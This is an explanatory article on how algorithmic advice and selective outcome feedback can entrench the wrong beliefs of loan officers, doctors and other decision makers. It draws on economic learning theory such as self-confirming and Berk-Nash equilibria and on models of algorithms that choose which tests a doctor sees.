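# How algorithmic advice can entrench a user's wrong beliefs

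## What does it mean for advice to entrench a wrong belief?

Lenders, hospitals and courts use algorithms to advise people who then make the final decision. A loan officer gets a recommendation to approve or refuse, a doctor gets a list of tests worth running, and a judge gets a score for the risk that a defendant will not return to court. People in these jobs receive such advice hundreds of times, and they form beliefs about their cases, about how good the algorithm is and about how good they are themselves. Experience sometimes cannot correct the wrong beliefs, because neither the advice nor the outcomes that the person sees contain the information needed to correct them.

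A lending example shows most of the elements of entrenchment. Suppose a loan officer believes that seasonal workers often default on their loans, when they rarely do. A seasonal worker applies, an algorithm advises refusal, and the officer, who was already inclined to refuse, does so. Nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so the officer has no new evidence against the belief when the next seasonal worker applies.

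### One round of the interaction

Each round has five steps: the case, the advice, the decision, the outcome, and any change the outcome makes to the officer's belief. The problem in the lending case is in the last two steps. We can see why with a few made-up numbers.

Say the officer believes that either 40% or 10% of seasonal workers default. The true rate is 10%. The officer gives the 40% figure a probability of 80%, so they estimate the default risk as 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. If the lender loses money on any group that defaults more than 20% of the time, refusing seasonal workers is sensible given the officer's beliefs.

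What would it take to change the officer's mind? The standard answer from probability theory is Bayesian updating, a rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The officer asks how probable the new observation was under each hypothesis, and shifts belief towards the hypothesis that made it more probable. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if 40% default ÷ probability of the observation if 10% default)

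The officer starts at odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the 40% figure. Suppose they approve one loan, and the borrower repays. Repayment had a probability of 60% under the 40% figure and 90% under the 10% figure, so the officer multiplies the odds by two thirds. Their confidence in the 40% figure falls from 80% to about 73%. Six repayments in a row would reduce it to 26% and the estimated default risk to just under 18%, at which point the officer would start routinely approving seasonal workers. A default would multiply the odds by four, cancelling the effect of between three and four repayments. But if the true default rate is one in ten, the repayments outweigh the defaults over any long run of loans.

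Now suppose the officer refuses. They then observe nothing, as they would under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Their belief stays at 80% after one refusal or a thousand, without any mistake in their reasoning.

If the algorithm had recommended approval, the officer might have tried a few loans and learned from them, which could have broken this pattern. Instead it recommended refusal, which can strengthen the officer's mistaken belief if they take it as a second opinion. If they think a refusal is twice as likely when the 40% figure is true as when it is false, the odds double to 8 to 1 and the belief rises to 89%. This update is right if the algorithm has evidence of its own, but if it learned from the same lender's files that shaped the officer's view, the officer counts the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study this error, known as correlation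 neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

Missing outcomes are a familiar problem in real lending. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a microlending company where human loan officers decided on applications. The company had repayment data only for the loans its officers approved. When the algorithm would have refused somewhom an officer had approved, D'Amour could check who was right. He couldn't check when the algorithm would have approved someone whom an officer had refused, because no loan was made. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court can't learn whether a defendant would have failed to return if the judge keeps the defendant in jail.

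D'Amour also points out that the two kinds of mistake fall on different people. The lender loses money on a bad approval and sees the loss, but a bad refusal mostly harms the applicant, and nobody sees that harm. The lender therefore feels little of the harm from its own wrong belief and has one less reason to re-examine it.

### Misbeliefs and entrenched misbeliefs

The *user* is the person who receives the algorithm's advice and makes the final decision. A *misbelief* is a user's belief that differs from the truth. A misbelief is *entrenched* when further rounds of the same interaction do not correct it.

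The words "of the same interaction" matter because other evidence could still correct the belief. The loan officer would abandon it if the lender approved every tenth applicant at random for a month, and might abandon it after talking to a colleague from another bank. The belief is entrenched because more of the same interaction doesn't change it. Entrenchment is therefore different from slow learning. A user who gives too little weight to each repayment will still correct their belief, though it may take years longer, whereas an officer who only refuses loans never sees a repayment to learn from. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the user takes the best action given their beliefs, and the resulting data never contradict those beliefs.

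A single error is different from a wrong belief. An officer with perfectly accurate beliefs will still approve some people who default, since one in ten does, and nothing about the officer needs correcting. Someone can also hold a wrong belief for a long time without making an error, if the cases where it would matter do not come up.

### What the belief is about

The officer is wrong about seasonal workers, but users can also be wrong about the algorithm, thinking it better or worse than it is. The same gap in the outcomes can keep them from correcting that opinion. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, a theoretical paper in *Management Science*, considers a decision maker who supervises a machine on tasks such as whether to perform a biopsy, and who checks whether the machine was right only when they decide to act. Such a person may never find out whether the machine is better than they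 are.

Users can also be wrong about their own skill. The loan officer's record contains only the loans they approved. If they are cautious, nearly all of those borrowers repaid, and the officer may well conclude that they are good at spotting bad risks. The creditworthy people they turned away do not appear in the record. The same problem arises when algorithms are judged by approved loans alone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports findings that testing credit-lending algorithms only on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate the algorithms are for everyone who applies.

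These beliefs reinforce one another. An officer who overrates their own judgment will blame the algorithm when the two disagree, and will then have less reason to test the belief about seasonal workers that caused the disagreement. It is often hard to tell from the decisions alone which belief produced them.

### What the advice consists of

*Advice* here means anything the algorithm offers to inform a decision. It can be a recommended action, as in the lending case, or a prediction, which leaves the user to decide what to do. For example, American judges see risk scores before deciding on pretrial release. Noti and Chen (2022) use this setting in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* to ask when an algorithm should show its prediction at all.

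An algorithm may also only choose which information the user looks at. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) describe a doctor who can run a limited number of tests on each patient. The algorithm picks the tests, and the doctor makes the diagnosis based on their own beliefs about what each result means. Such advice can keep a wrong belief in place solely through what it leaves out, without making any claim about the disease. In an example from *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026), a doctor who always gets chest X-rays and blood cultures for suspected pneumonia never sees an oxygen saturation reading, and so never learns how much such a reading should count.

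The form of the advice affects what a user could learn from it, even in principle. If the advice is "refuse", the loan officer learns which side of some threshold the applicant fell on. If it is "34% risk of default", the officer learns much more, and can check a long series of such figures against actual defaults. A list of tests to run gives the user almost no information about the answer, but it determines what they can learn from the outcome.

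### What the user finds out afterwards

*Outcome feedback* is what the user later learns about how a case turned out. It is *full* if the user gets it whatever they do. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella will find out either way if it rains. Feedback is *selective* if the user gets it only for some cases, typically those in which they acted, as with loans, bail and biopsies. It is *absent* if the user never learns how any of the cases turned out.

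*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of selective feedback in a footnote. In the first, every case has an outcome, but some outcomes stay hidden. For example, a patient either has a tumour or does not, even if the doctor decides against a biopsy. In the second, the outcome exists only if the user acts, as with the repayment of a loan. A hidden outcome can still correct a wrong belief if it surfaces another way, for instance when the patient falls ill a year later. A refused loan has no repayment history to discover, so the lender can get one only by lending.

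Participants in laboratory studies of AI advice usually don't learn whether their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 included any condition in which participants learned the correct answers. Much of what researchers know about how people use algorithmic advice therefore comes from people who had little chance to find out whether the advice was good.

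Full feedback may not correct a wrong belief either. The doctor in the pneumonia example may learn every patient's true diagnosis but still learn nothing directly about oxygen saturation, because they never see a reading to compare with the diagnosis.

### Over-reliance, algorithm aversion and complementarity

Most research on algorithmic advice concerns whether people follow it when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the field, gives the usual definitions: *over-reliance* is accepting incorrect advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. Both are behaviours, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses this by distinguishing over-reliance from trust, which is a state of mind.

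A misbelief is also a state of mind, so misbelief and over-reliance can each occur without the other. An officer with ten minutes left before closing may accept a bad recommendation without believing anything false about seasonal workers, the algorithm or themselves. The officer in the lending case does over-rely by the definition above, since they accepted wrong advice, but they would have refused the loan without it. Teaching them to be warier of the algorithm would therefore leave their false belief unchanged. The lender also could not easily detect the over-reliance, because nobody has observed the outcome that would show the advice was wrong.

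*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to ignore good advice because it comes from an algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term for people's habit of choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical one, and found it stronger in people who had watched the algorithm perform and make mistakes. Aversion in this original sense comes from feedback, whereas the loan officer's problem is a lack of it. But aversion can presumably also lead to a lack of feedback, because a user who drops an algorithm after a couple of visible errors and stops looking at its recommendations no longer sees evidence that might have changed their mind.

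Most of these arrangements are set up in the hope of *complementarity*, which Amin and colleagues define as a person with AI assistance doing better than either the person or the AI alone. This is a stricter standard than improvement, because an officer may decide better with the algorithm than without it and still do worse than the algorithm alone.

### Good decisions today, a misbelief tomorrow

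Bad decisions can be an unreliable sign of entrenched misbeliefs, as the medical example shows. A *feature* is a piece of information about a case, such as a test result. Its *informativeness* is how much it would improve the prediction if the user weighted it correctly. Its *divergence* is the gap between the weight the user gives it and its true weight.

Noti and colleagues imagine an algorithm choosing between a throat culture, which the doctor has used for years and knows how to read, and a newer blood test, which is more informative but has more divergence because the doctor would misread it. The throat culture may well be the better choice for today's patient, and if so, an algorithm built to help the doctor be right will recommend it. It will recommend the throat culture for later patients for the same reason. Each diagnosis is as good as this doctor could have made it, but the doctor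 goes on misjudging the blood test indefinitely.

How much the algorithm's designers care about later patients determines whether it should accept some worse diagnoses now so that the doctor learns the better test. Their *patience*, or discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the algorithm's objective weighs later rounds relative to the present one. Near 0, only today's patient matters, so the familiar test is the better choice as long as the doctor would misread the new one badly enough to make a worse diagnosis with it. A few weeks of mistakes can be worth the later improvement if patience is near 1.

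A doctor's wrong belief about a test may also do harm when the doctor never sees that test's result. In the setting of Guan and colleagues, test results are correlated, so a doctor who sees an X-ray can roughly guess the oxygen reading and will take that guess into account. Because of the wrong belief, the doctor then gives the guess the wrong weight in the diagnosis.

### Two loops

So far, the algorithm has stayed fixed while the user's beliefs may or may not have changed. In this one loop, advice shapes decisions, decisions shape which outcomes the user sees, and those outcomes shape the beliefs the user brings to the next case. The algorithm can be accurate throughout and serve exactly the user's goal.

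Developers update many algorithms on new data, which include decisions that the algorithms' own advice has influenced. This creates another loop, the *retraining loop*. If the lender in the example builds next year's version from this year's repayments, the data will include no seasonal workers, because the officer refused them all.

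## Why can a wrong belief survive unlimited experience?

Since the 1970s, economists and psychologists have studied how beliefs like the loan officer's can persist. Their explanations require only that a person repeatedly face the same choice and learn from the results.

Suppose a doctor can choose between two treatments for an illness. The doctor knows that the established treatment succeeds 45% of the time. The new treatment succeeds 70% of the time, but the doctor doesn't know this and starts out regarding every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). The average of these rates is 50%, so the new treatment looks slightly better and the doctor tries it.

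With a uniform prior, Bayesian updating reduces to a simple rule:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (patients treated + 2)

If the first patient recovers, the estimate rises to two thirds. With probability 0.3 the first patient does not recover, and the estimate falls to one third. That is below 45%, so a doctor who wants the best for the current patient goes back to the established treatment. The doctor then learns nothing more about the new treatment, so he or she makes the same choice for the next patient, and the estimate stays at one third for the rest of the doctor's career.

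The doctor can abandon the better treatment even after a good start. If the first patient recovers and the next two do not, the estimate falls to 40% and the doctor stops using the treatment. Adding up the probabilities of all such unlucky sequences gives a chance of about 41% that the doctor eventually abandons the better treatment for good.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, named the state that this doctor shares with the loan officer. They defined it for games with several players, but it applies just as well to one person who makes the same decision repeatedly. The exact definition has two conditions:

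- The person's action is the best one given their beliefs.
- The person's beliefs about what follows from that action are correct.

Neither condition restricts what the person believes about actions they do not take. The doctor expects the established treatment to succeed 45% of the time, and it does. The doctor also believes the new treatment succeeds a third of the time, and given that belief, the established one is the right choice. Any estimate of the new treatment below 45% would fit the doctor's experience equally well, so treating a thousand more patients the same way could not narrow it down.

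The better-known Nash equilibrium is stricter, because it requires correct beliefs even about the results of actions that nobody takes. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, link the weaker concept to economist Frank Hahn's 1973 view that an equilibrium is a state in which learning is exhausted. Learning can end before the learner reaches the truth. They also credit Pierpaolo Battigalli with an early version of the concept from 1987.

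### What it costs to find out

One more patient on the new treatment might start to put the doctor right. For that patient, though, it looks like a bad bet. The doctor expects a one-in-three chance of success instead of 45%, which is a loss of 0.117 successes. The benefit comes later, if at all. By the doctor's own estimate, there is a one-in-three chance that the patient recovers. The estimate would then go back up to 50%, and each later patient could expect a gain of 0.05 over the established treatment. A doctor with patience δ values those later gains at

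1/3 × 0.05 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

which exceeds 0.117 once δ is above 0.875. (The real threshold is somewhat lower, since the doctor could switch back if later results were poor.)

A doctor with a patience of 0.9 tries the new treatment again after one failure but gives up after two in a row, when the estimate has fallen to 25%. The treatment fails for both of the first two patients with probability 9%, whereas the impatient doctor has a 30% chance of giving up after the first. Patience makes a doctor less likely to fall into the trap, but it is hard to expect of doctors, because the patient who gets the doubtful treatment takes the risk and later patients get the benefit.

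Economists call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. In 1974 Rothschild showed that a seller who experiments with prices optimally may never discover the demand for the product, because stopping the experiments can be the right decision given what the seller knows. According to *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021), the probability of getting stuck on the wrong action goes to zero as the learner comes to value future payoffs as much as present ones, provided that the learner's hypotheses include the truth.

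### Why the surviving errors are mostly pessimistic

If the doctor had overrated a poor new treatment, they would have kept using it, and the failures would have lowered their estimate. An underestimate isn't corrected this way, because a doctor who stops using a treatment sees no more of its results. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. They showed that people who repeat what worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and particularly against risky and novel ones. Ordinary learning can produce this caution, though observers tend to attribute it to character or culture.

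Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who still choose an option, but less often, once they think badly of it. A doctor who kept giving the new treatment to one patient in twenty would eventually correct the estimate, but the wrong belief would last a long time.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. Suppose the doctor resolves to treat ten patients before judging the new treatment. The chance of rejecting it after those ten is then about 5%. But slower learners also take longer to drop bad options. If the new treatment really succeeded only 20% of the time, the doctor would give up an expected 2.5 recoveries among those ten patients.

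### Confidence that experience never tests

Selective feedback can also make people too optimistic about their own skill, as with the loan officer whose record contains only approved loans. This can happen even to someone with no skill. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants, 70 of whom would do the job well, and hires 20 based on interviews that work no better than choosing at random. About 14 of the 20 will do well, and the employer will credit the interviews, without seeing that about 70% of the rejected applicants would have done well too.

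Psychologists call this unearned confidence the illusion of validity. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth modelled how people maintain it, based on how often they get positive and negative feedback and how much each kind matters to them. In *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), a later review of research on judgment, they argued that harmful behaviour can persist if people's ability to learn is seriously deficient. They doubted that higher stakes would help, since experiments had found that larger payoffs do not necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence. Some researchers had replied that people will consult experts or decision aids when enough is at stake. Einhorn and Hogarth pointed out that this assumes people know that they don't know, and an employer with 14 good hires out of 20 has little reason to doubt their own judgment.

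### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The doctor with the uniform prior considered every possible success rate, including the right one, and lacked only evidence. But a learner may have a *misspecified model*, a set of hypotheses that leaves out the true one. No amount of evidence can then lead the learner to the truth.

A coin gives the simplest case, which Esponda and Pouzo use in their overview. Someone is sure that a coin lands heads 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the time, when in fact it is fair. After enough flips this person becomes practically certain of 60%. That hypothesis is wrong, but it has the smallest *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the data:

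divergence = sum over outcomes of (true probability) × ln(true probability ÷ probability under the hypothesis)

The divergence is a hypothesis's average penalty, per observation, for giving too little probability to what actually happens. It is zero for a hypothesis that matches the true probabilities exactly and positive for any other. For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.020 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 30% hypothesis. This small difference accumulates with every flip, and after 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 800 in favour of 60%. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian learner's belief concentrates on whichever hypotheses have the smallest divergence.

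The coin produces the same flips whatever the observer thinks of it. A doctor or loan officer decides which data will exist. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's result to this situation. For one person who settles on an action a, the definition again has two conditions:

- The action a gives the highest expected payoff under the person's belief.
- The belief puts all its weight on hypotheses θ that minimise K(θ, a), the divergence from the data that a generates:

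K(θ, a) = sum over outcomes y of Q(y | a) × ln[Q(y | a) ÷ Qθ(y | a)]

Here Q(y | a) is the true probability of outcome y after action a, and Qθ(y | a) is its probability under hypothesis θ. If the person alternates between actions, the divergence is an average weighted by how often they take each one. Actions they never take have zero weight, so the data don't constrain beliefs about them. If the truth is among the hypotheses, the smallest possible divergence is zero, so the person is right about the consequences of a and the state is an ordinary self-confirming equilibrium.

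Even full feedback may not correct a wrong belief if the person's model is misspecified. Esponda and Pouzo analyse an instructor who sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees the next performance. The two performances are independent, and the instructor's comments have no effect. A worse performance therefore tends to follow an exceptionally good one, and a better performance tends to follow an exceptionally bad one. The instructor's model doesn't allow for this regression to the mean.

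If the instructor praises everyone above average and criticises everyone below it, performance falls by an average of 0.8 standard deviations after praise and rises by 0.8 after criticism. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. In equilibrium they criticise some above-average performances too, and only the penalty for being unfair keeps them from criticising more. The instructor sees every outcome but doesn't allow for regression to the mean. An instructor who did would learn from the same students that neither praise nor criticism has any effect.

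### Which of these states last

Learners do not necessarily reach an equilibrium just because one exists. Fudenberg and colleagues worked out which Berk-Nash equilibria can be long-run outcomes. If a learner's actions settle down, they settle on what they call a uniform equilibrium. Roughly, the action must be a best choice under each of the best-fitting hypotheses, since the learner's belief may swing from one to another. If the action is the only best choice under every belief over those hypotheses, it is also stable, so a learner who starts close enough to such beliefs will very probably settle on it for good.

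In the paper's example of an under-investment trap, a person chooses between no effort (0), some effort (1) and high effort (2). The true chances of success are 1/12, 1/2 and 9/10. A success earns points equal to the effort, and each unit of effort subtracts half a point. High effort is best, with an expected gain of 0.8 points. But the person underestimates how much effort matters. They think the chances are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, with all three shifted up or down by the same amount, at most 1/4, depending on their talent.

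Someone who makes no effort succeeds one time in twelve. This rate exactly matches the person's model if their talent is the lowest possible, because 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. They then calculate that high effort would succeed only five times in twelve and lose them a sixth of a point on average, so they keep making no effort. High effort is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues show that both outcomes have some chance of becoming permanent, whatever weights the person initially gives to the different levels of talent.

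Patience doesn't protect such learners the way it protects the doctor with the uniform prior. In a modified version of the treatment example, the new treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the established one 40%, but the doctor considers only two rates for the new one, 25% and 75%. Each success triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each failure triples them in favour of 25%. Successes and failures are equally common, so the odds move up and down without settling. Sooner or later a bad run makes the doctor nearly sure of 25%, and the doctor stops using the new treatment. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that this happens with probability 1 at any patience below 1, even though the new treatment is better and the doctor thought from the start that it might be.

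Some misspecified learners never settle on an action. In another example from Esponda and Pouzo, a seller can charge 2 or 10. The low price brings in 68 on average and the high one 20, but the seller's assumptions about demand rule out the true figures. Long spells at the low price make the high price look attractive, and a few rounds at the high price reverse that impression. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 once in every 36 rounds and believes that both prices earn about 67. The seller keeps trying both prices but never learns that the low one earns more than three times as much as the high one.

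### Overconfidence and misdirected learning

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies learners whose false assumption is about their own ability. They are certain that they are better than they are, and they use their results to learn about something else, such as the talent of their team.

In a simplified version of their model, a manager decides how much work to delegate. The result of each project equals the manager's skill plus the team's talent, minus half the gap between the amount delegated and that talent. Skill and talent are both 0, but the manager is sure that their own skill is 1.

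At first the manager has the right opinion of the team, expects an average result of 1, and gets 0. The manager doesn't question their own skill, so they conclude that the team is worse than they thought. A talent of −0.67 would explain the shortfall. It would lower the result by 0.67 directly, and by another 0.33 because the manager had delegated too much to a weak team. The manager therefore takes over more of the work. Since the team is no worse than before, this lowers the result by 0.33. The manager expected 0.33, gets −0.33, and thinks even less of the team. The decline ends when the manager puts the team's talent at −2. They then expect results of −1 and get −1, so the results no longer surprise them.

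If the manager had been unable to change the delegation, the belief would have stopped at −0.67. Changing it in response to what they learned tripled the error. Higher stakes also increase the error, contrary to the common intuition that people judge more accurately when mistakes do more harm. If each point of misjudgment causes a loss of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the final belief about the team is −10.

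Underconfidence is much less harmful than overconfidence. A manager who puts their own skill at −1 gets better results than expected, credits the team and delegates too much. The results then suffer, which limits the manager's optimism about the team, and the final loss can't exceed the original underestimate of 1. Heidhues and colleagues also find that overconfidence does no lasting damage if the right decision depends only on the combined ability of manager and team. In that case, the manager underrates the team by exactly enough to cancel their overrating of themselves, and so still makes the right decision.

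Heidhues and colleagues assume that the manager never questions their own skill. They defend this assumption by citing psychologists who find that people are extremely reluctant to lower their opinions of themselves. They also show that a manager who observes their own contributions with a flattering bias would reach the same belief about the team, even if they start out unsure of their skill.

### What frees the learner

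The doctor with the uniform prior stays wrong only because four conditions hold at once. The new treatment produces evidence only when the doctor uses it, the doctor expects to lose too much by using it, every patient presents the same choice, and no evidence arrives from elsewhere. A change in any of these conditions can be enough to correct the belief.

Chance variation between patients is one such change. Suppose one patient in fifty is allergic to the established treatment and has to have the new one. About twenty of the next thousand patients will then get the new treatment, and about fourteen of them will recover. Together with the original failure, these results bring the doctor's estimate of the new treatment's success rate to 65%. But the variation has to be large enough to change the doctor's decisions. If the established treatment's success rate only varied between 42% and 48%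 from patient to patient, the doctor would still choose it every time and learn nothing about the new one.

Outside data correct the doctor's estimate faster. A published trial in which 350 of 500 patients recovered would bring it to 70% at once. An algorithm that sometimes recommends the less favoured option could supply similar evidence.

For someone with a misspecified model, the effect of new data depends on what the model leaves out. The instructor would lose the wrong belief by tossing a coin to decide whether to praise or criticise. Each comment would then follow good and bad performances equally often, so the average change after each would be zero, and the instructor would correctly conclude that neither has an effect, even without knowing about regression to the mean. Reading the records of other instructors who praise good performances and criticise bad ones would strengthen the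 wrong belief. The seller already tries both prices and would instead need to consider a different demand curve.

It is less clear what prompts people to consider a new hypothesis. The theory mostly assumes that they never do, and Esponda and Pouzo say that research on how people select and replace their models is still emerging. Poor predictions might make someone suspicious, but a wrong model doesn't always produce them. In the long run, the overconfident manager predicts the average result correctly, and Heidhues and colleagues show that the spread of results around that average also matches the manager's model.

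## How can an accurate, well-meaning algorithm keep a user's mistake in place?

The doctor who chose between two treatments also determined which evidence they would see. When an algorithm picks a doctor's diagnostic tests, it determines the evidence instead. Noti and colleagues used a model simple enough to solve completely to show that such an algorithm can leave the doctor permanently wrong about one of the tests, even if it has the exact value of each test and its only objective is accurate diagnosis.

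### The model

The doctor has to predict a quantity y, such as a patient's risk of a bacterial infection. Its true value is a weighted sum of n features, which here are test results:

y = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Each result x is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The results are independent, so a high reading on one test doesn't help predict the others. The weight a is how much y rises when that result rises by one standard deviation. The doctor has their own weights, h₁ to hₙ, some of which may be wrong.

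In each round the algorithm picks at most k tests, since tests take time and money. The doctor orders only these, perhaps because an insurer won't pay for others, and predicts y by applying their weights h to the results. A test that the doctor hasn't run adds nothing to the prediction, because the best guess for its result is the average, 0. Afterwards the doctor's weights for the tests they ran move closer to the truth, and the other weights don't change.

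The algorithm has access to the true weights, the doctor's weights and the doctor's learning rate. It is designed to minimise the doctor's squared error, but it can only choose tests. If it could send the doctor the true weights, a single message would end the problem.

### What it costs to show a test or hide it

Subtracting the doctor's prediction from the truth gives the error. If the doctor has the constant c right, this is

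error = (sum over hidden tests of a × x) + (sum over shown tests of (a − h) × x)

To get the mean squared error, we square this and average over patients. Products of two different results average to zero, because the results are independent with mean zero, and each x² averages 1. That leaves

mean squared error = (sum over hidden tests of a²) + (sum over shown tests of (a − h)²)

(A doctor who is wrong about c has a further error that is the same whichever tests they see, so it doesn't affect the choice.)

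A hidden test therefore costs a², which is its informativeness. A shown test costs (a − h)², the square of its divergence. The value of showing a test is the difference between the two:

a² − (a − h)² = 2ah − h² = h × (2a − h)

Suppose a test's true weight is a, a positive number, and a doctor gives it weight h. Seeing the result improves the doctor's predictions only if h is between 0 and 2a. A doctor who gives the test one and a half times its true weight still predicts better with it than without it, but one who gives it more than double its true weight, or the wrong sign, would predict better without it. Noti and colleagues call this the tradeoff between informativeness and divergence.

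The formula gives different results for the two ways of misjudging a test. A doctor who gives a test too little weight, but with the right sign, always gains from seeing it. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026), a theoretical paper on strategic communication, proves a similar result for people who respond to evidence by moving only part of the way from their old belief to the correct new one. Extra information never makes their decisions worse on average.

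An algorithm that chooses tests for a doctor will tend to show the ones the doctor underrates, which lets the doctor learn, and hide the ones the doctor badly overrates, so those overestimates persist. This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, which mostly preserves underestimates.

### Three tests

In Noti and colleagues' main example, a doctor can run up to three tests. The doctor reads test 2 perfectly, overrates test 3 somewhat and overrates test 1 badly.

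| Test | True weight a | Doctor's weight h | Cost if hidden | Cost if shown | Value of showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

For a single patient, the best choice is to show tests 2 and 3, which gives an error of 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0925. Showing all three gives 0.2525. Running no tests gives 0.14, so this doctor would do better with no tests than with all three, even though test 1 is the most informative.

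An algorithm that can show only a few tests can also leave out one that the doctor underrates. If the doctor gave test 1 a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.8, showing it would be worth 0.0275, and an algorithm limited to one test would still show test 2.

Hiding information can help even users whose beliefs are right. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) simulated a user who assesses about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis area and knows how 44 characteristics of a home, including price, tend to go together. They scaled the loss to equal 1 when the user sees no characteristics. The loss was 0.24 when the user saw all 43 characteristics other than price, and 0.16 when an algorithm picked ten to show for each home. They explain that weak predictors can add noise to the user's estimate of the home's value.

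The best fixed list of ten features that they tried did much worse, with a loss of 0.39. Their algorithm has the full record of each home before it chooses, whereas the one in Noti and colleagues' model has to choose before anyone knows the test results. A list that changes from case to case also shows the user more features, though the user in this simulation has nothing to learn from them.

### The same doctor, patient after patient

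Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm shows tests 2 and 3, the doctor's error is 0.0925 for the first patient. The doctor then learns the true weight of test 3, and the error falls to 0.09. It stays there for every later patient because the doctor never sees test 1 and so never finds out that they overrate it.

If the algorithm shows all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later patient. Compared with showing only tests 2 and 3, the total error is higher over two patients (0.2525 against 0.1825) but lower over three (0.2525 against 0.2725) and over a hundred (about 0.25 against 9).

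An algorithm that had no information about the doctor's weights and showed everything would do better in this comparison. It would serve the first patient badly, but it would teach the doctor by accident. Lasting harm comes from the algorithm that takes careful account of the doctor's current mistakes but not of their ability to learn. This second choice is between working with what the user already understands and helping them understand more. Noti and colleagues call it the tradeoff between a fixed and a growth mindset.

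Patience settles the choice. Showing test 1 costs an extra 0.16 for the first patient and saves 0.09 for each later one, so it is worthwhile if

0.09 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) > 0.16

which means a patience δ above 0.64. Patience can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. At 0.64, the doctor and the algorithm can expect to see 2.8 patients together, which fits with the three patients above.

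Most doctors see far more than three patients, so a fast learner should nearly always get the chance to learn. But designers don't automatically make an algorithm put that much weight on future cases. If they build it to get each case right and judge it one case at a time, they have in effect set δ to 0, however long the doctor will use it.

### Why the algorithm never gets round to the difficult test

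Noti and colleagues proved that showing the familiar tests first and introducing the difficult one later, as a sensible teacher might, cannot do better than the best policy of showing the same set of tests every time.

The proof first shows that a good policy must eventually stop changing. If the algorithm keeps returning to a test, the doctor eventually learns its weight almost exactly. Among tests the doctor knows that well, the most informative are the best to show, so from some point on the algorithm does better by showing only those.

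Now suppose a policy shows one set of tests, B, for one patient and another set, A, for every patient after that. If the round of B isn't worth the delay in getting to A, the algorithm should have switched to A a round earlier. If it is, another round of B must also be worth the delay. The doctor has just had practice with the tests in B and so reads them at least as well as before, while the tests that belong only to A are exactly as useful as they were, because the doctor hasn't seen them in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so showing B forever is at least as good as switching. In both cases, a policy with one fewer round before the final set does at least as well. Repeating the argument removes every change of set.

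This result means that if the best policy leaves test 1 out of the first patient's workup, it also leaves it out for every later patient. The misbelief of a doctor who overrates the test is then entrenched from the first day, even if they see every patient's true diagnosis.

### How patience and learning speed change the choice

Because the best policy never changes, the algorithm can give each test a single score. Let φ(t) be the share of the squared divergence that remains after the doctor has used a test t times. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The score of a test is

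score = a² − λ × (a − h)²

where h is the doctor's initial weight and

λ = (1 − δ) × [φ(0) + δφ(1) + δ²φ(2) + …]

(Noti and colleagues' own formula leaves out the factor 1 − δ, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The algorithm sorts the tests by score and shows the top k, leaving out any with a negative score.

λ measures how heavily the doctor's initial mistake counts against a test. When the algorithm has no patience, λ is 1 and a test's score is just its value for a single patient. λ shrinks as the algorithm's patience grows or the doctor learns faster, so the algorithm shifts towards more informative tests. If its patience is close enough to 1, the algorithm picks the k most informative tests, however badly the doctor misreads them at first.

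The timing of the learning matters too. If two doctors make the same improvements in a different order, the one who makes the large improvements early will get a set of tests at least as informative as the other's.

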